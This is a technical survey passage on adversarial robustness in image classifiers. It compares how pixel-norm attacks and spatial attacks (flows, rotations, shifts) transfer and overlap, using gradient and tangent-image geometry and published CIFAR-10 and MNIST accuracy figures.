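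The flow result is sensitive to the size of the training attack, which can overshoot its nominal limit. When Laidlaw and colleagues forced every training image back inside the limit, flow accuracy in the own-network version fell from 46.4% to 17.9%, while $\ell_\infty$ accuracy rose from 30.2% to 35.7%. In the AlexNet version, lowering the limit from 1.0 to 0.7 reduced flow accuracy from 64.5% to 33.2% and raised $\ell_\infty$ accuracy to 35.5%. A network thus has to train on fairly large image changes to resist these flows, and making those changes larger reduces its pixel robustness somewhat.

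The AlexNet version beats flow training even against flow attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that the flow-trained network had trained on too small a range of flows. When they doubled the limit used in training, its accuracy under the original flow attack rose to 76.1%.

Alaifari and colleagues reported a similar surprise on MNIST, where networks trained against PGD resisted deformations better than networks trained against the deformation attack ADef. ADef stops as soon as the label changes, whereas PGD keeps raising the loss within its limit, so ADef may produce rather weak training images. The result is good evidence that pixel training can help against deformations, but not that it is the best defence.

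### The same pixel accuracy with 2% or 48% flow accuracy

Dai and colleagues study how to update a defended network when a new attack appears. They prove a bound on how much worse the network can do under one attack than under another. Let $D_1(x)$ be the furthest that the first attack can move the network's raw output scores from their values on the clean image $x$, measured in the $\ell_2$ norm, and let $D_2(x)$ be the same for the second attack. If $\mathcal{L}_1$ is the larger of the two average losses, then with probability at least $1-\rho$ over a random sample of $n$ images,

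$$\mathcal{L}_1 - \mathcal{L}_2 \le \frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(D_1(x_i) + D_2(x_i)\big) + M_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

$M_1$ limits how fast the loss can change with the output scores, and $M_2$ is the largest possible loss. The last term covers sampling error and is about 1.4% of the largest loss with 10,000 images and $\rho = 0.05$.

The proof relies on the fact that if neither attack can move the output far from its value on the clean image, the outputs under the two attacks are close to each other, and so are the losses.

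The theorem makes no assumption about how the attacks are related, so it applies equally to pixel changes and rotations and to pixel changes and flows. It doesn't prove that the attacks overlap, because even if pixel training reduces how far pixel attacks move the output, the bound stays large when flows can still move it a long way. The theorem also requires a loss that is bounded and has no sudden jumps. The error rate jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so the theorem doesn't directly limit the difference between two robust accuracies.

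It does suggest defending the network by penalising it during training when an attack changes its output. Dai and colleagues added this penalty to $\ell_2$ training on CIFAR-10, using only pixel changes. Accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks barely changed, from 69.7% to 69.8%, but accuracy under flow attacks rose from 2.1% to 48.2%. Clean accuracy fell by less than 2 points.

The two networks are equally robust to the pixel attack they trained on, but they differ by 46 points under flows. This counts against the view that pixel and flow robustness simply rise together. Training on pixel changes alone can produce a lot of flow robustness, but accuracy under the pixel attack is a poor guide to how much.

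A penalty based on random noise, which requires no search for attacks, also helped. In an $\ell_\infty$-trained network, it raised accuracy against flow attacks from 6.3% to 42.3%, though $\ell_\infty$ accuracy fell from 51.0% to 40.6%. A generally steadier output, rather than resistance to particular pixel attacks, may therefore be what carries over to flows. The test could also overstate the gain, because Dai and colleagues searched for flows with 20 gradient steps, and a penalty that flattens the output can make gradients less useful to an attacker. They used a stronger set of attacks for the pixel norms.

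Accuracy also depends on how the attack warps the picture. Under Elastic, another warping attack, the $\ell_2$- and $\ell_\infty$-trained networks without a penalty kept 45.1% and 51.0% accuracy, compared with 0.8% and 6.3% under the flow attack of Xiao and colleagues. Without a standard network for comparison, we can't tell how much of the accuracy under Elastic comes from pixel training.

Dai and colleagues also took a CIFAR-10 network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and trained it further on flows. Its accuracy under flows rose from 14.9% to 55.9%, but its accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks fell from 51.4% to 31.1%. When they instead trained on whichever attack did more damage to each image, the network reached 57.4% under flows and 44.1% under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Most of the loss in pixel robustness therefore came from leaving pixel attacks out of the later training. The remaining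 loss of about 7 points is small compared with the gain of more than 40 points under flows.

### Flow training does much less against pixel attacks

Training against pixel attacks helps against spatial attacks more than the reverse. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, the CIFAR-10 network trained against flow attacks, which are spatial, had 0.1% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 0.2% under $\ell_2$ attacks. Doubling the flow limit in training raised these to only 0.2% and 0.5%.

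*Joint Adversarial Training* reports a larger benefit. Training on flows raised accuracy under 20-step PGD, with a pixel limit of 8/255, from 0.0% to 18.7%. But 20 steps may be too few for these networks. One network in the paper, trained on flows and pixel changes together, had 64.0% accuracy under 20 steps and 52.7% under 100. Laidlaw and colleagues used AutoAttack, which combines four strong attacks, so their near-zero result is probably more reliable. They tested only the usual pixel limits, so a small benefit at lower limits is still possible.

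One would expect this kind of imbalance if small flows are nearly a subset of pixel changes. Training against every change in the pixel ball covers most of the changes a very small flow can make, but training against flows leaves out most of the ball.

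## Whether the two attacks use the same pixel directions

*Joint Adversarial Training* inferred from accuracy figures that the two attacks share a subspace of pixel directions. We can check much of this with calculus, because a very small change of any kind affects the loss only through the loss gradient, so we can work out which part of the gradient each attack can use. *Invariant backpropagation* (2015) had already discussed the two ingredients of this analysis together, the loss gradient used in adversarial training and the tangent images used in an older method called tangent propagation.

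### The gradient and the tangent images

Write $g = \nabla_x L$ for the loss gradient at the clean picture. For a small change $\delta$,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g \cdot \delta$$

An $\ell_\infty$ attacker raises each pixel value by $\varepsilon$ where $g$ is positive and lowers it by the same amount where $g$ is negative. This raises the loss by about $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon\|g\|_1$. An $\ell_2$ attacker moves the image along $g$, which raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$.

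For a movement, differentiating the moved picture with respect to each of the three RT parameters gives the tangent images

$$T_u = -\frac{\partial x}{\partial u}, \qquad T_v = -\frac{\partial x}{\partial v}, \qquad T_\theta = v\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial u} - u\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial v}$$

with $u$ and $v$ measured from the centre and the angle in radians. The slope $\partial x/\partial u$ is the rate at which the colours change from left to right. The minus sign appears because a rightward shift gives each pixel the colour that was on its left. A small rotation is a shift that varies across the picture. One degree moves the middle of a CIFAR-10 picture's border by 0.27 pixels and leaves the centre where it was.

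A small RT movement changes the picture by $\delta u\, T_u + \delta v\, T_v + \theta\, T_\theta$. If the shifts may be at most $a$ and $b$ and the angle at most $c$, the best such movement gains

$$a\,|g \cdot T_u| + b\,|g \cdot T_v| + c\,|g \cdot T_\theta|$$

In the picture with a black left half and a white right half, $T_v$ is zero because nothing changes vertically. Along the edge, $T_u$ is −1, while $T_\theta$ is proportional to the distance from the centre and has opposite signs above and below it, so $T_u$ and $T_\theta$ are at right angles. A one-degree rotation changes this picture by about 1.6 in the $\ell_2$ norm, about three times the usual pixel limit of 0.5.

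### Three directions among 3,072

To see how much of the gradient a small movement can use, put the tangent images into a matrix $J$ as its columns and project $g$ onto their span:

$$\rho = \frac{\|Pg\|_2^2}{\|g\|_2^2}, \qquad P = J(J^\top J)^{-1}J^\top$$

This is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the span. Its square root is the cosine between the $\ell_2$ attack and the small movement closest to it. Kanbak and colleagues use the same projection in each step of ManiFool.

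A random gradient spreads its energy evenly over all $d$ dimensions on average, so the share of its energy expected in the span by chance is the span's dimension divided by $d$. For the RT attack on CIFAR-10, that is $3/3072$, or about 0.1%, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.03. A trained network's gradient is not random, and its share could be much larger if the network relies heavily on where an edge lies. Even a measured share of 1% would be about ten times the chance level.

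Movement can still be harmful when only a tiny share of the gradient's energy lies along the tangent directions, because tangent images can be very long. On the black-white picture, a one-pixel shift has an $\ell_2$ norm of 9.8. To gain as much as an $\ell_2$ attack of size 0.5, it needs a cosine of only $0.5/9.8 \approx 0.05$ with the gradient. A network could therefore be as sensitive to the shift as to the pixel attack with only 0.26% of its gradient's energy in the shift's direction. Photographs have softer edges and shorter tangent images, so they need a larger share, but the same reasoning applies.

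### What a flow can reach

A flow's displacement $f_p$ at pixel $p$ has a horizontal and a vertical part, so each pixel has two tangent images. Each tangent image is zero except at that pixel, where it holds the slopes of the red, green and blue values in one direction. If the horizontal and vertical slopes are not proportional across the three colours, a flow can change the pixel's colour in two of its three dimensions. For a whole CIFAR-10 image, the tangent images can span up to 2,048 of the 3,072 dimensions, and a random gradient would on average have two thirds of its energy in a span of that size.

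In a grey picture stored with three equal colour channels, both slopes change red, green and blue together, so a flow can change only the brightness of each pixel. These changes cover at most a third of the dimensions of pixel space. A single-channel picture, as in MNIST, has only brightness, so a flow can lighten or darken every pixel except those in flat areas, where the slope is zero.

Flows and pixel attacks therefore overlap by construction, so we would learn very little about the network from finding that most of a pixel attack's energy lies in the span of the flows. The limits on size and smoothness distinguish the two attacks.

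Take the limit on size first. Let $D_p$ be the gradient at pixel $p$ times the slopes there, as in ADef but with the loss gradient. A flow gains $\sum_p f_p \cdot D_p$. If no displacement may be longer than $\tau$, the best flow gains $\tau\sum_p \|D_p\|_2$, which for a single-channel picture equals

$$\tau \sum_p |g_p|\,\|\nabla x_p\|_2$$

The $\ell_\infty$ attack gains $\varepsilon\sum_p |g_p|$. So to first order, a flow on a single-channel image is an $\ell_\infty$ attack whose limit at each pixel is $\tau$ times the local slope. With $\tau = 0.3$ pixels, that limit equals 8/255 where the brightness changes by about 0.10 per pixel, and it is higher on sharper edges.

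On MNIST, where strokes have sharp edges, the spatial attacks of Alaifari and colleagues moved the most displaced pixel by 1.1 to 1.2 pixels on average and changed the most altered pixel value by about 0.75. Pixel attacks on MNIST were usually limited to changes of 0.1 to 0.3. The spatial attacks changed the image in directions that an $\ell_\infty$ attack can also use, but by much larger amounts.

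A smoothness requirement restricts the attack in another way. Alaifari and colleagues show that, with a smoothing filter, the flow depends on a smoothed version of $D$. Where neighbouring pixels would need to move in opposite directions, the smoothing cancels their contributions. A whole-image shift is the extreme case, since one displacement has to serve every pixel. Its gain for a shift of length $\tau$ is at most

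$$\tau\,\Big\|\sum_p D_p\Big\|_2 \;\le\; \tau\sum_p \|D_p\|_2$$

### A row of seven pixels

Suppose an image shows a grey bar with soft edges on a black background, with brightness 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0. The loss gradient is 3 at the second pixel, 2 at the fourth, either 3 or −3 at the sixth, and zero elsewhere. If the sixth value is 3, the loss rises when both edges get lighter, and if it is −3, the loss rises when the left edge gets lighter and the right edge gets darker.

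The pixel attack may change every value by 0.03, and the spatial attacks may move content by up to 0.3 pixels horizontally.

| | Gradient 3, 2, 3 | Gradient 3, 2, −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the pixel attack | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Gain from the best flow | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Gain from the best whole-row shift | 0 | 0.36 |
| Share of gradient energy along the shift | 0% | 55% |
| Share of gradient energy the flow can reach | 82% | 82% |

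The flow changes each edge pixel by $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$, twice the pixel limit, which raises the loss by 0.18 at each. It gains nothing at the fourth pixel, because that pixel's neighbours have the same brightness. In the first case, the flow has to widen the bar by moving its two edges apart. A whole-row shift lightens one edge and darkens the other, so the effects on the loss cancel. In the second case, the loss rises when the bar moves left, so a whole-row shift raises it as much as the flow can.

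The chance level for the shift is one direction in seven, or 14%, so 0% and 55% are both informative. The flow can reach six of the seven pixels, so its chance level is 86%. Its 82% share is by far the largest in the table but slightly below chance.

### Shrinking the whole gradient or only its flow part

The link between the pixel gradient and the flow gradient suggests two ways of defending a network. Xia and Li (2020), in *Improving Resistance to Adversarial Deformations by Regularizing Gradients*, compared them. The chain rule behind the gradient search for rotations also applies to flows and gives

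$$\|\nabla_f L\|_2 \le C\,\|g\|_2$$

where $C$ is the largest factor by which resampling can amplify a displacement. It is large when a picture has steep slopes. Penalising the size of $g$ during training should therefore also reduce sensitivity to small flows. The bound is loose, though, because much of $g$ may lie in flat areas, and penalising the flow gradient directly should work better.

On CIFAR-10, Xia and Li chose penalty strengths that gave similar clean accuracy. These are their results for a small VGG network under three flow attacks.

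| Training | Clean | 20 gradient steps | Attack of Xiao and colleagues | Gradient-free attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.1% | 10.5% | 18.2% | 6.2% |
| Penalty on the pixel gradient | 82.9% | 49.8% | 31.0% | 27.6% |
| Penalty on the flow gradient | 82.5% | 60.4% | 63.3% | 57.1% |

As predicted, shrinking the pixel gradient helps against all three flow attacks, and shrinking only the part that flows can use helps more. Misleading gradients are unlikely to explain this, because the gap is among the largest for the attack that needs no gradients.

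By the bound, a small pixel gradient guarantees a small flow gradient, but a network with a small flow gradient can still respond strongly to pixel changes wherever the picture is flat. This may partly explain why pixel training protects against small flows while flow training does little against pixel attacks.

The same reasoning applies to tiny rotations and shifts, since $|g\cdot T| \le \|g\|_2\|T\|_2$. If pixel training shrinks the gradient $g$, it should help against a rotation of a fraction of a degree. Several studies found that it does harm, but at rotations of 10° or more, where the first-order approximation no longer holds.

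### Rotations of 30° and the kinks in resampling

A 30° rotation moves the corners of a CIFAR-10 picture by 11 pixels, which is far outside the linear range. If the brightness near a corner changes by 0.1 per pixel, the tangent image predicts a change of more than 1.0, the full range from black to white. The predicted direction is also wrong. When the black-white edge shifts by three pixels, the tangent image predicts a change of −3 in one column, but the real change is −1 in each of three columns. The cosine between the predicted and real changes is $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$. For a shift of $k$ pixels, it is $1/\sqrt{k}$.

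The uneven loss surfaces for rotations and shifts suggest that the network's response is also nonlinear. Even for small flows, one linear step is seldom enough to fool the classifier. ADef needed about four steps on average on ImageNet and four to seven on MNIST.

With bilinear interpolation, tangent images can fail however small the movement. Shifting the black-white picture slightly to the right darkens the first white column, while shifting it slightly to the left lightens the last black column. These changes affect different pixels, so they are at right angles and no single tangent image can describe both.

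The cause is that bilinear interpolation joins neighbouring pixel values with straight lines, which meet at a kink wherever the slopes on the two sides differ. Sampling at a distance $h$ of less than one pixel along a row changes the value by exactly

$$h\,\frac{x_{p+1}-x_{p-1}}{2} + |h|\,\frac{x_{p+1}-2x_p+x_{p-1}}{2}$$

The first term is the ordinary tangent, with the slope averaged over both sides. The second has the same sign whichever way the picture moves. Like the first, it shrinks in proportion to $h$, so their relative sizes stay the same however small the movement.

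Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, worked out what these terms do to a classifier's margin, the gap between its score for the predicted class and its score for a chosen competitor. For one kind of movement with strength $sU$, where $U$ lies between −1 and 1, the change predicted from the margin's gradient is

$$s\,(L\,U + K\,|U|)$$

plus an error that shrinks with $s^2$. $L$ comes from the slopes and $K$ from the kinks. The contributions to $K$ from different pixels may cancel, in which case the plain tangent is accurate after all.

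In practice they did not cancel. On 256 CIFAR-10 images, with rotation alone and $s = 0.10$, the plain tangent had a root-mean-square error of 0.098. Adding the absolute-value term reduced it to 0.002. These errors are differences between two predictions that both treat the network as linear. Measured against the network's real margin, the error fell from 0.100 to 0.013.

When an image is both rotated and shifted, the horizontal displacement of a pixel depends on the sum of a shift term and a rotation term. The absolute value of a sum is not the sum of the absolute values, so correcting each movement separately leaves an error that is also proportional to $s$. On 96 other CIFAR-10 pictures, the typical error in the real margin was 0.518 for the plain tangent, 0.195 with separate corrections and 0.117 with a joint correction. Most of the remaining error came from the network's curvature (0.115),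 and little came from resampling (0.028).

The movements can be very small. In a search on 512 further pictures, Bounja and Sakat allowed at most 0.2° of rotation and 0.1 pixels of shift. Movements chosen with the plain tangent left an average margin of 4.69, compared with 4.34 for those chosen with the joint correction. Bicubic interpolation, which joins the pixels with smooth curves, largely avoids the problem.

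The kinks also increase the number of dimensions that small movements can span. In a small RT movement, all pixels in a row have the same horizontal displacement, and all pixels in a column have the same vertical displacement, so each of the 32 rows and 32 columns can add its own absolute-value term. Together with the three ordinary tangent images, small movements of a CIFAR-10 picture can span up to $3 + 32 + 32 = 67$ dimensions, or 2.2% of the space. The attacker still chooses only three numbers and cannot reach most of that span, but the baseline for the gradient's share in it is 2.2% rather than 0.1%.

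### What it costs to ignore a set of directions

Geometry also gives an estimate of how strongly two kinds of robustness must conflict. Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, studied pixel noise and colour changes, such as shifts of hue. Suppose a network can do its task only if its gradient responds by at least $C$ along some direction $w$, so that $g \cdot w \ge C$. Without further demands, the shortest gradient that manages this has length $C/\|w\|_2$. If the network must also ignore every direction in a subspace $V$, it can use only the part of $w$ outside $V$, and the shortest gradient has length

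$$\frac{C}{\text{dist}(w, V)} = \frac{C}{\|w\|_2\sqrt{1-\rho_w}}$$

where $\rho_w$ is the share of $w$'s energy in $V$. A longer gradient means a larger gain for the pixel attacker. Xie and colleagues take $V$ to be the span of small colour changes and conclude that colour robustness and pixel robustness conflict to first order. On CIFAR-100, one existing defence kept 25.5% accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ attack but only 2.9% under a colour attack, while another kept 4.7% and 30.3%.

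Their theorem shows that the required gradient gets longer whenever $w$ lies partly inside $V$. It does not show by how much, and for spatial attacks that makes all the difference. The same algebra applies with tangent images in place of colour changes:

| Small movements the network must ignore | Share of $w$ inside the span | Increase in the shortest gradient |
|---|---|---|
| RT, at the chance level | 0.1% | 0.05% |
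| RT, if half the task direction were movement | 50% | 41% |
| All flows of a colour picture, at the chance level | 67% | 73% |

A classifier can ignore tiny rotations and shifts and lose almost nothing, unless its task depends on position. It would lose much more by ignoring all tiny flows. This is impossible on a single-channel image whose brightness changes at every pixel, because the flows then span the whole pixel space and the classifier's gradient would have to be zero.

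These figures do not match the transfer results, in which pixel training is more compatible with flow robustness than with RT robustness. Real networks only need to reduce their response to flows, not remove it, and pixel training does that by shrinking the gradient everywhere. The conflict between pixel training and robustness to rotations of 10° or 30° must come from something a first-order calculation leaves out.

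### Subspaces measured for pixel attacks

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, computed the smallest $\ell_2$ pixel change that takes each of many ImageNet pictures to the decision boundary of the network CaffeNet. These changes lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input. A random vector from the span of the leading 100 directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of other pictures, compared with 10% for an unrestricted random vector of the same length.

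That subspace is shared between pictures, while tangent images differ from one picture to the next. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* applies one flow to many pictures, but the resulting pixel change depends on where each picture's edges are. Comparing the subspace with spatial attacks would therefore require finding the tangent images separately for each picture.

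Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021) came closest to measuring whether the two attacks use the same pixel directions, in *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*. They attacked two CIFAR-10 networks under the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, found the main directions of the $\ell_2$ changes and measured how strongly all three kinds of change used each one. In the standard network, the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ changes spread over almost all of the roughly 3,000 directions. In the network trained with TRADES against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, all three kinds of change concentrated in the leading 250.

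Patil and colleagues attribute this to the curvature of the decision boundary. Where the boundary is nearly flat, all attacks use the same gradient $g$ and tend to change the image in similar directions. The directions never match exactly, because an $\ell_2$ attack follows $g$ while an $\ell_\infty$ attack follows only the signs of its entries. If those entries were normally distributed, the cosine between the two directions would be about 0.80.

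In this experiment, "concentrated" means that the average squared projection fell below 10% of its maximum outside the leading 250 directions. More than 2,800 directions remain, and if each held just under 10%, together they would hold more energy than 250 directions at the full maximum. The result shows that robust training brings different pixel attacks closer together, but not that 250 directions contain nearly all of the attacks' energy.

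In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) computed seven directions in the 784-dimensional pixel space for each MNIST picture. They used the network's weights and which of its units were active, but no attack. They then removed the part of each attack's change that lay along those directions, using $\ell_2$ attacks limited to 10% of the picture's norm. This reduced the attacks' success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing seven random directions reduced it only to 25.4%.

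This is stronger evidence than a projection, because it shows that the attack depends on the deleted part. It may still overstate how much of the attack lies in the subspace, because a change that only just crosses the decision boundary fails after losing even a small component, as the slight drop for random directions suggests. In the opposite experiment, moving pictures along the seven directions by up to three times the attack's limit fooled the network on 7.8% of pictures, compared with 1.9% for random directions.

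The number of directions an attack uses also depends on the network. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) computed the cosine between each attack and a network's leading singular directions, which are the directions the network amplifies most. The attacks used all 20 of the directions examined in an ordinary network but concentrated on a few in a network trained to be compressible. A subspace found in one network may therefore be a poor predictor of the directions attacks use in another.

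### How close anyone has come to measuring spatial attacks

None of these experiments included a spatial attack. In *TaFD*, Xie and colleagues compared five attacks on CIFAR-100, including the spatial flow attack of Xiao and colleagues. They used t-SNE, a method that places similar items near each other in a two-dimensional plot. Most of the attacks overlapped with no clear boundaries when compared by their changes in pixel space, but all five formed separate clusters when compared by their frequency spectra.

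The first map does not show that the two attacks share a subspace, nor does the second show that they are independent. t-SNE is designed to keep near neighbours together and does not preserve angles. A Fourier transform preserves all angles, and preserves distances up to a possible rescaling, so the clusters must come from how the spectra are summarised, probably as the amount of energy at each frequency. Two attacks can have different spectra and still raise the loss along some of the same directions.

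A second line of work measures how the gradient relates to natural variation in pictures. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) estimated the directions in which a picture can change and still look like the training data. The fraction of the gradient along these directions was 0.31 for a standard model and 0.68 for an adversarially trained one. Small movements of a picture should mostly lie along these directions, so pixel training might turn the gradient towards such movements, which would help explain a conflict. But the directions also include changes of shape, thickness and lighting, so movements may account for very little of the increase.

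The network's sensitivity along these directions also depends on the length of the gradient. Going from 0.31 to 0.68 multiplies the relative size of this component by at most 2.2. If training also shrinks the gradient by more than a factor of 2.2, the network becomes less sensitive along these directions, even though a larger fraction of its gradient points there.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions of variation in natural images with those in the images that a model groups together. It uses principal angles, which are the angles between the best-matching directions of two subspaces, paired one after another. In the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour picture, robust models matched natural images only marginally better than other models did, and hardly better than chance. Principal angles would be the natural tool for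 comparing pixel attacks with flows, provided the chance level was also reported.

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, have already done half of this measurement for rotations and shifts. They measured how strongly hundreds of trained image models respond to infinitesimal movements of the image. For a classifier's output scores, this response is the gradient of each score multiplied by a tangent image, the same kind of product as $g \cdot T$. Dividing it by the lengths of the gradient and the tangent image would give a cosine. Without that step, a low response could mean that the network responds weakly to movement in particular or that its gradient is small overall.

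No published study appears to have taken that step for rotations, shifts or flows and compared the result with pixel attacks on the same network, so the shared subspace in *Joint Adversarial Training* is still an inference from transfer. For small flows, a weak form of this inference is safe, because most pixel directions on a textured picture are also flow directions. It is still unknown whether trained networks are especially sensitive along the directions that both attacks can reach, and whether the share of the gradient that lies along rotations and shifts is anywhere above chance.

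## Whether the two attacks break the same images, and what combining them does

Published accuracies are no substitute for measuring pixel directions, but they are enough to estimate whether the two attacks break the same images. As before, $A_0$, $A_P$ and $A_S$ are a network's clean accuracy and its accuracy under the pixel and spatial attacks. Write $A_\cup$ for its accuracy under the union attack. If surviving one attack gives no information about surviving the other,

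$$A_\cup = \frac{A_P A_S}{A_0}$$

If one attack breaks every image that the other breaks, $A_\cup$ is the smaller of $A_P$ and $A_S$. For a classifier with 80% clean accuracy, 60% under the pixel attack and 40% under the spatial attack, accuracy under the union attack would be 30% if the attacks were independent, 40% if the spatial attack broke every image that the pixel attack broke, and 20% if they never broke the same image.

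### The overlap depends on how the network was trained

Rowe and colleagues published all four accuracies for a set of CIFAR-10 networks. The networks were trained with TRADES, in which a weight $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises changes in the output under attack. Some were trained only on pixel attacks, and others on the union attack, the combined attack, or a random choice among pixel, RT and combined attacks for each image ("all three" in the table). The pixel-trained network with $\beta = 6$ came from the original TRADES study, and Rowe and colleagues trained the rest. The two predictions are calculated from the published averages and do not appear in the paper.

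| Training | $\beta$ | Clean | PGD | RT | Union, if independent | Union, observed | Union, if contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 3 | 86.4% | 54.1% | 15.5% | 9.7% | 9.9% | 15.5% |
| Pixel | 6 | 84.9% | 56.6% | 18.5% | 12.3% | 11.2% | 18.5% |
| Union | 6 | 84.7% | 54.8% | 77.4% | 50.0% | 53.7% | 54.8% |
| Combined | 6 | 82.8% | 44.5% | 68.0% | 36.5% | 42.8% | 44.5% |
| All three | 6 | 83.7% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 49.1% | 53.5% | 54.0% |

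The two attacks are almost exactly independent on the pixel-trained network with $\beta = 3$. PGD breaks 37% of the images that this network classifies correctly, and 38% of those that the RT attack breaks.

For the network trained on all three attacks, PGD breaks nearly all (94%) of the images that the RT attack breaks, compared with 35% of all the images the network classifies correctly.

In the pixel-trained network with $\beta = 6$, slightly fewer images survive both attacks than independence predicts. About 20% of the images that survive PGD also survive the RT attack, compared with 26% of the images that PGD breaks. The shortfall is about 115 images out of 10,000, roughly six times what sampling error would produce, so it is unlikely to be chance. It is about the same size with Adaptive AutoAttack, a stronger pixel attack that Rowe and colleagues also used (10.6% observed, 11.6% predicted).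 This is a mild conflict at the level of single images, but the network with $\beta = 3$ doesn't show it.

Much of the difference between the networks is probably due to how many images the RT attack can still break. It breaks 82% of the images that the first pixel-trained network classifies correctly, but only 9% for the network trained on all three attacks. That network has learned to resist rotations on the images where doing so is easy. The remaining 9% are likely to be images that are hard to classify in general, and noise breaks those too.

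### How far to trust the estimate

The main weakness is in how Rowe and colleagues ran the union attack. They kept whichever of the two attacked images had the higher loss, then checked whether the network misclassified it. But a misclassified image can have a lower loss than a correctly classified one. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.20 on the first image and each of the nine others about 0.09, it classifies that image correctly with a loss of 1.6. If it gives the correct class 0.45 on the second image and one other class 0.55, it misclassifies that image with a loss of only 0.8. The attack would keep the first image and miss the error on the second.

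This happened at least once. A standard MNIST network had 0.2% accuracy under the RT attack but 2.1% under the union attack, which can't be higher if it counts every failure. Such errors make the union accuracy too high and so exaggerate the overlap. If the same two-point error affected the CIFAR-10 network trained on all three attacks, its corrected union accuracy would be about 51.6%, roughly halfway between the values expected under independence and containment. For the pixel-trained networks, correcting such an error would move the result even further from containment.

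The formula also assumes that any image the network misclassifies without an attack is still misclassified under one. A few images could violate this assumption, since the grid's twelve evenly spaced angles from −30° to 30° do not include 0° and so leave out the unmoved picture. There can't be many, because the network would have to classify such an image correctly in all 300 moved versions.

Overlap does not show that the attacks exploit the same weakness. Suppose half of the test images are easy to classify and each attack breaks 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each attack breaks 70%. Within each half, the attacks are independent. Overall, each attack breaks 40% of the images and both break 25%, compared with the 16% that independence predicts. The extra overlap comes entirely from mixing easy and hard images. Conversely, attacks that tend to break different images could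 look independent if variation in difficulty cancels out that tendency.

### Training one network against either attack

Tramèr and Boneh counted an image as surviving only if neither attack fooled the network. They trained networks against both attacks using two strategies. The "max" strategy applies both attacks to each training image and trains on the more damaging result, while the "avg" strategy trains on both results. During training, the spatial attack tried ten random movements of each image and kept the most damaging one. In testing, it tried every movement on a grid. The tests used 1,000 images, with pixel limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 on CIFAR-10.

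| Dataset | Training | Clean | Pixel | RT | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Pixel | 99.1% | 91.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| MNIST | RT | 99.3% | 0.0% | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | Both, "max" | 98.9% | 89.6% | 85.6% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel | 92.0% | 71.0% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | RT | 94.9% | 0.0% | 82.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Both, "max" | 93.1% | 69.6% | 75.2% | 65.7% |

The "avg" strategy did about as well, with union accuracies of 82.9% and 65.2%.

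Tramèr and Boneh compare these results with a best case in which one network matches the accuracy of both specialised networks and its failures overlap completely. Its union accuracy would be the lower of the two specialised scores, which is 91.4% on MNIST and 71.0% on CIFAR-10. The networks trained with "max" fell short of this by 7.6 points on MNIST and 5.3 points on CIFAR-10.

The shortfall has two parts. On MNIST, the network's weaker score is 85.6%, so it loses 5.8 points because it is less robust than the specialised networks and 1.8 because the two attacks break partly different pictures. On CIFAR-10, it loses 1.4 points to weaker robustness and 3.9 to different pictures. Joint training therefore reduced pixel robustness only slightly on CIFAR-10, and most of the gap there comes from pictures that the network classifies correctly under pixel noise but not when they are moved.

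Even so, the failures overlap much more than independence predicts. If they were independent, the "max" networks would have union accuracies of 77.6% on MNIST and 56.2% on CIFAR-10, but the observed figures are 83.8% and 65.7%. Of the CIFAR-10 pictures, 65.7% survive both attacks, 13.4% survive exactly one, and 20.9% survive neither. Tramèr and Boneh note that most pictures are robust to all the attacks or to none, and suggest that some are easier to classify robustly whatever the attack, which fits the explanation by general difficulty.

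The result for their pixel-trained CIFAR-10 network is harder to explain. Of the 89 test pictures that survived the RT attack, 87 also survived the pixel attack. If the attacks were independent, about 69 would have, and the difference is nearly five times the sampling error. Almost every picture that the pixel attack broke was also broken by the RT attack, whereas the pixel-trained networks that Rowe and colleagues tested showed no such overlap. A flaw in the union attack can't account for this disagreement, because correcting it would widen the disagreement. The studies used different pixel limits, different forms of adversarial training and different grids, and no experiment has varied these one at a time. It is therefore unclear from the published figures whether the two attacks break the same pictures in networks trained only on pixel attacks.

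The jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks of Tramèr and Boneh also reached 100% accuracy on their training pictures, so they could fit pictures attacked in both ways and lost accuracy only on new ones. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised more because they learned no features that resist both attacks. With more training data, joint training might therefore reduce accuracy less.

Researchers are still trying to raise union accuracy with newer defences. Dai and colleagues report that their penalty on output changes raised it by 5.5 points across a pixel attack, a flow attack and a recolouring attack.

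### Recognising a rotated picture by its black corners

In a footnote, Tramèr and Boneh point out that a defender could do better on average without finding any features that resist both attacks. Their RT attack fills the empty parts of the frame with black, so a program could easily detect the black corners or strips, send images that have them to the RT-trained network, and send all others to the pixel-trained one.

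On CIFAR-10, this program would have about 71.0% accuracy under the pixel attack and 82.5% under the RT attack. The average, 76.8%, is higher than the 73.0% of the paper's best jointly trained network. Its union accuracy might not be higher, because a picture would have to survive the pixel attack on one network and the RT attack on the other. If the two networks fail on different pictures, many pictures would not survive both attacks.

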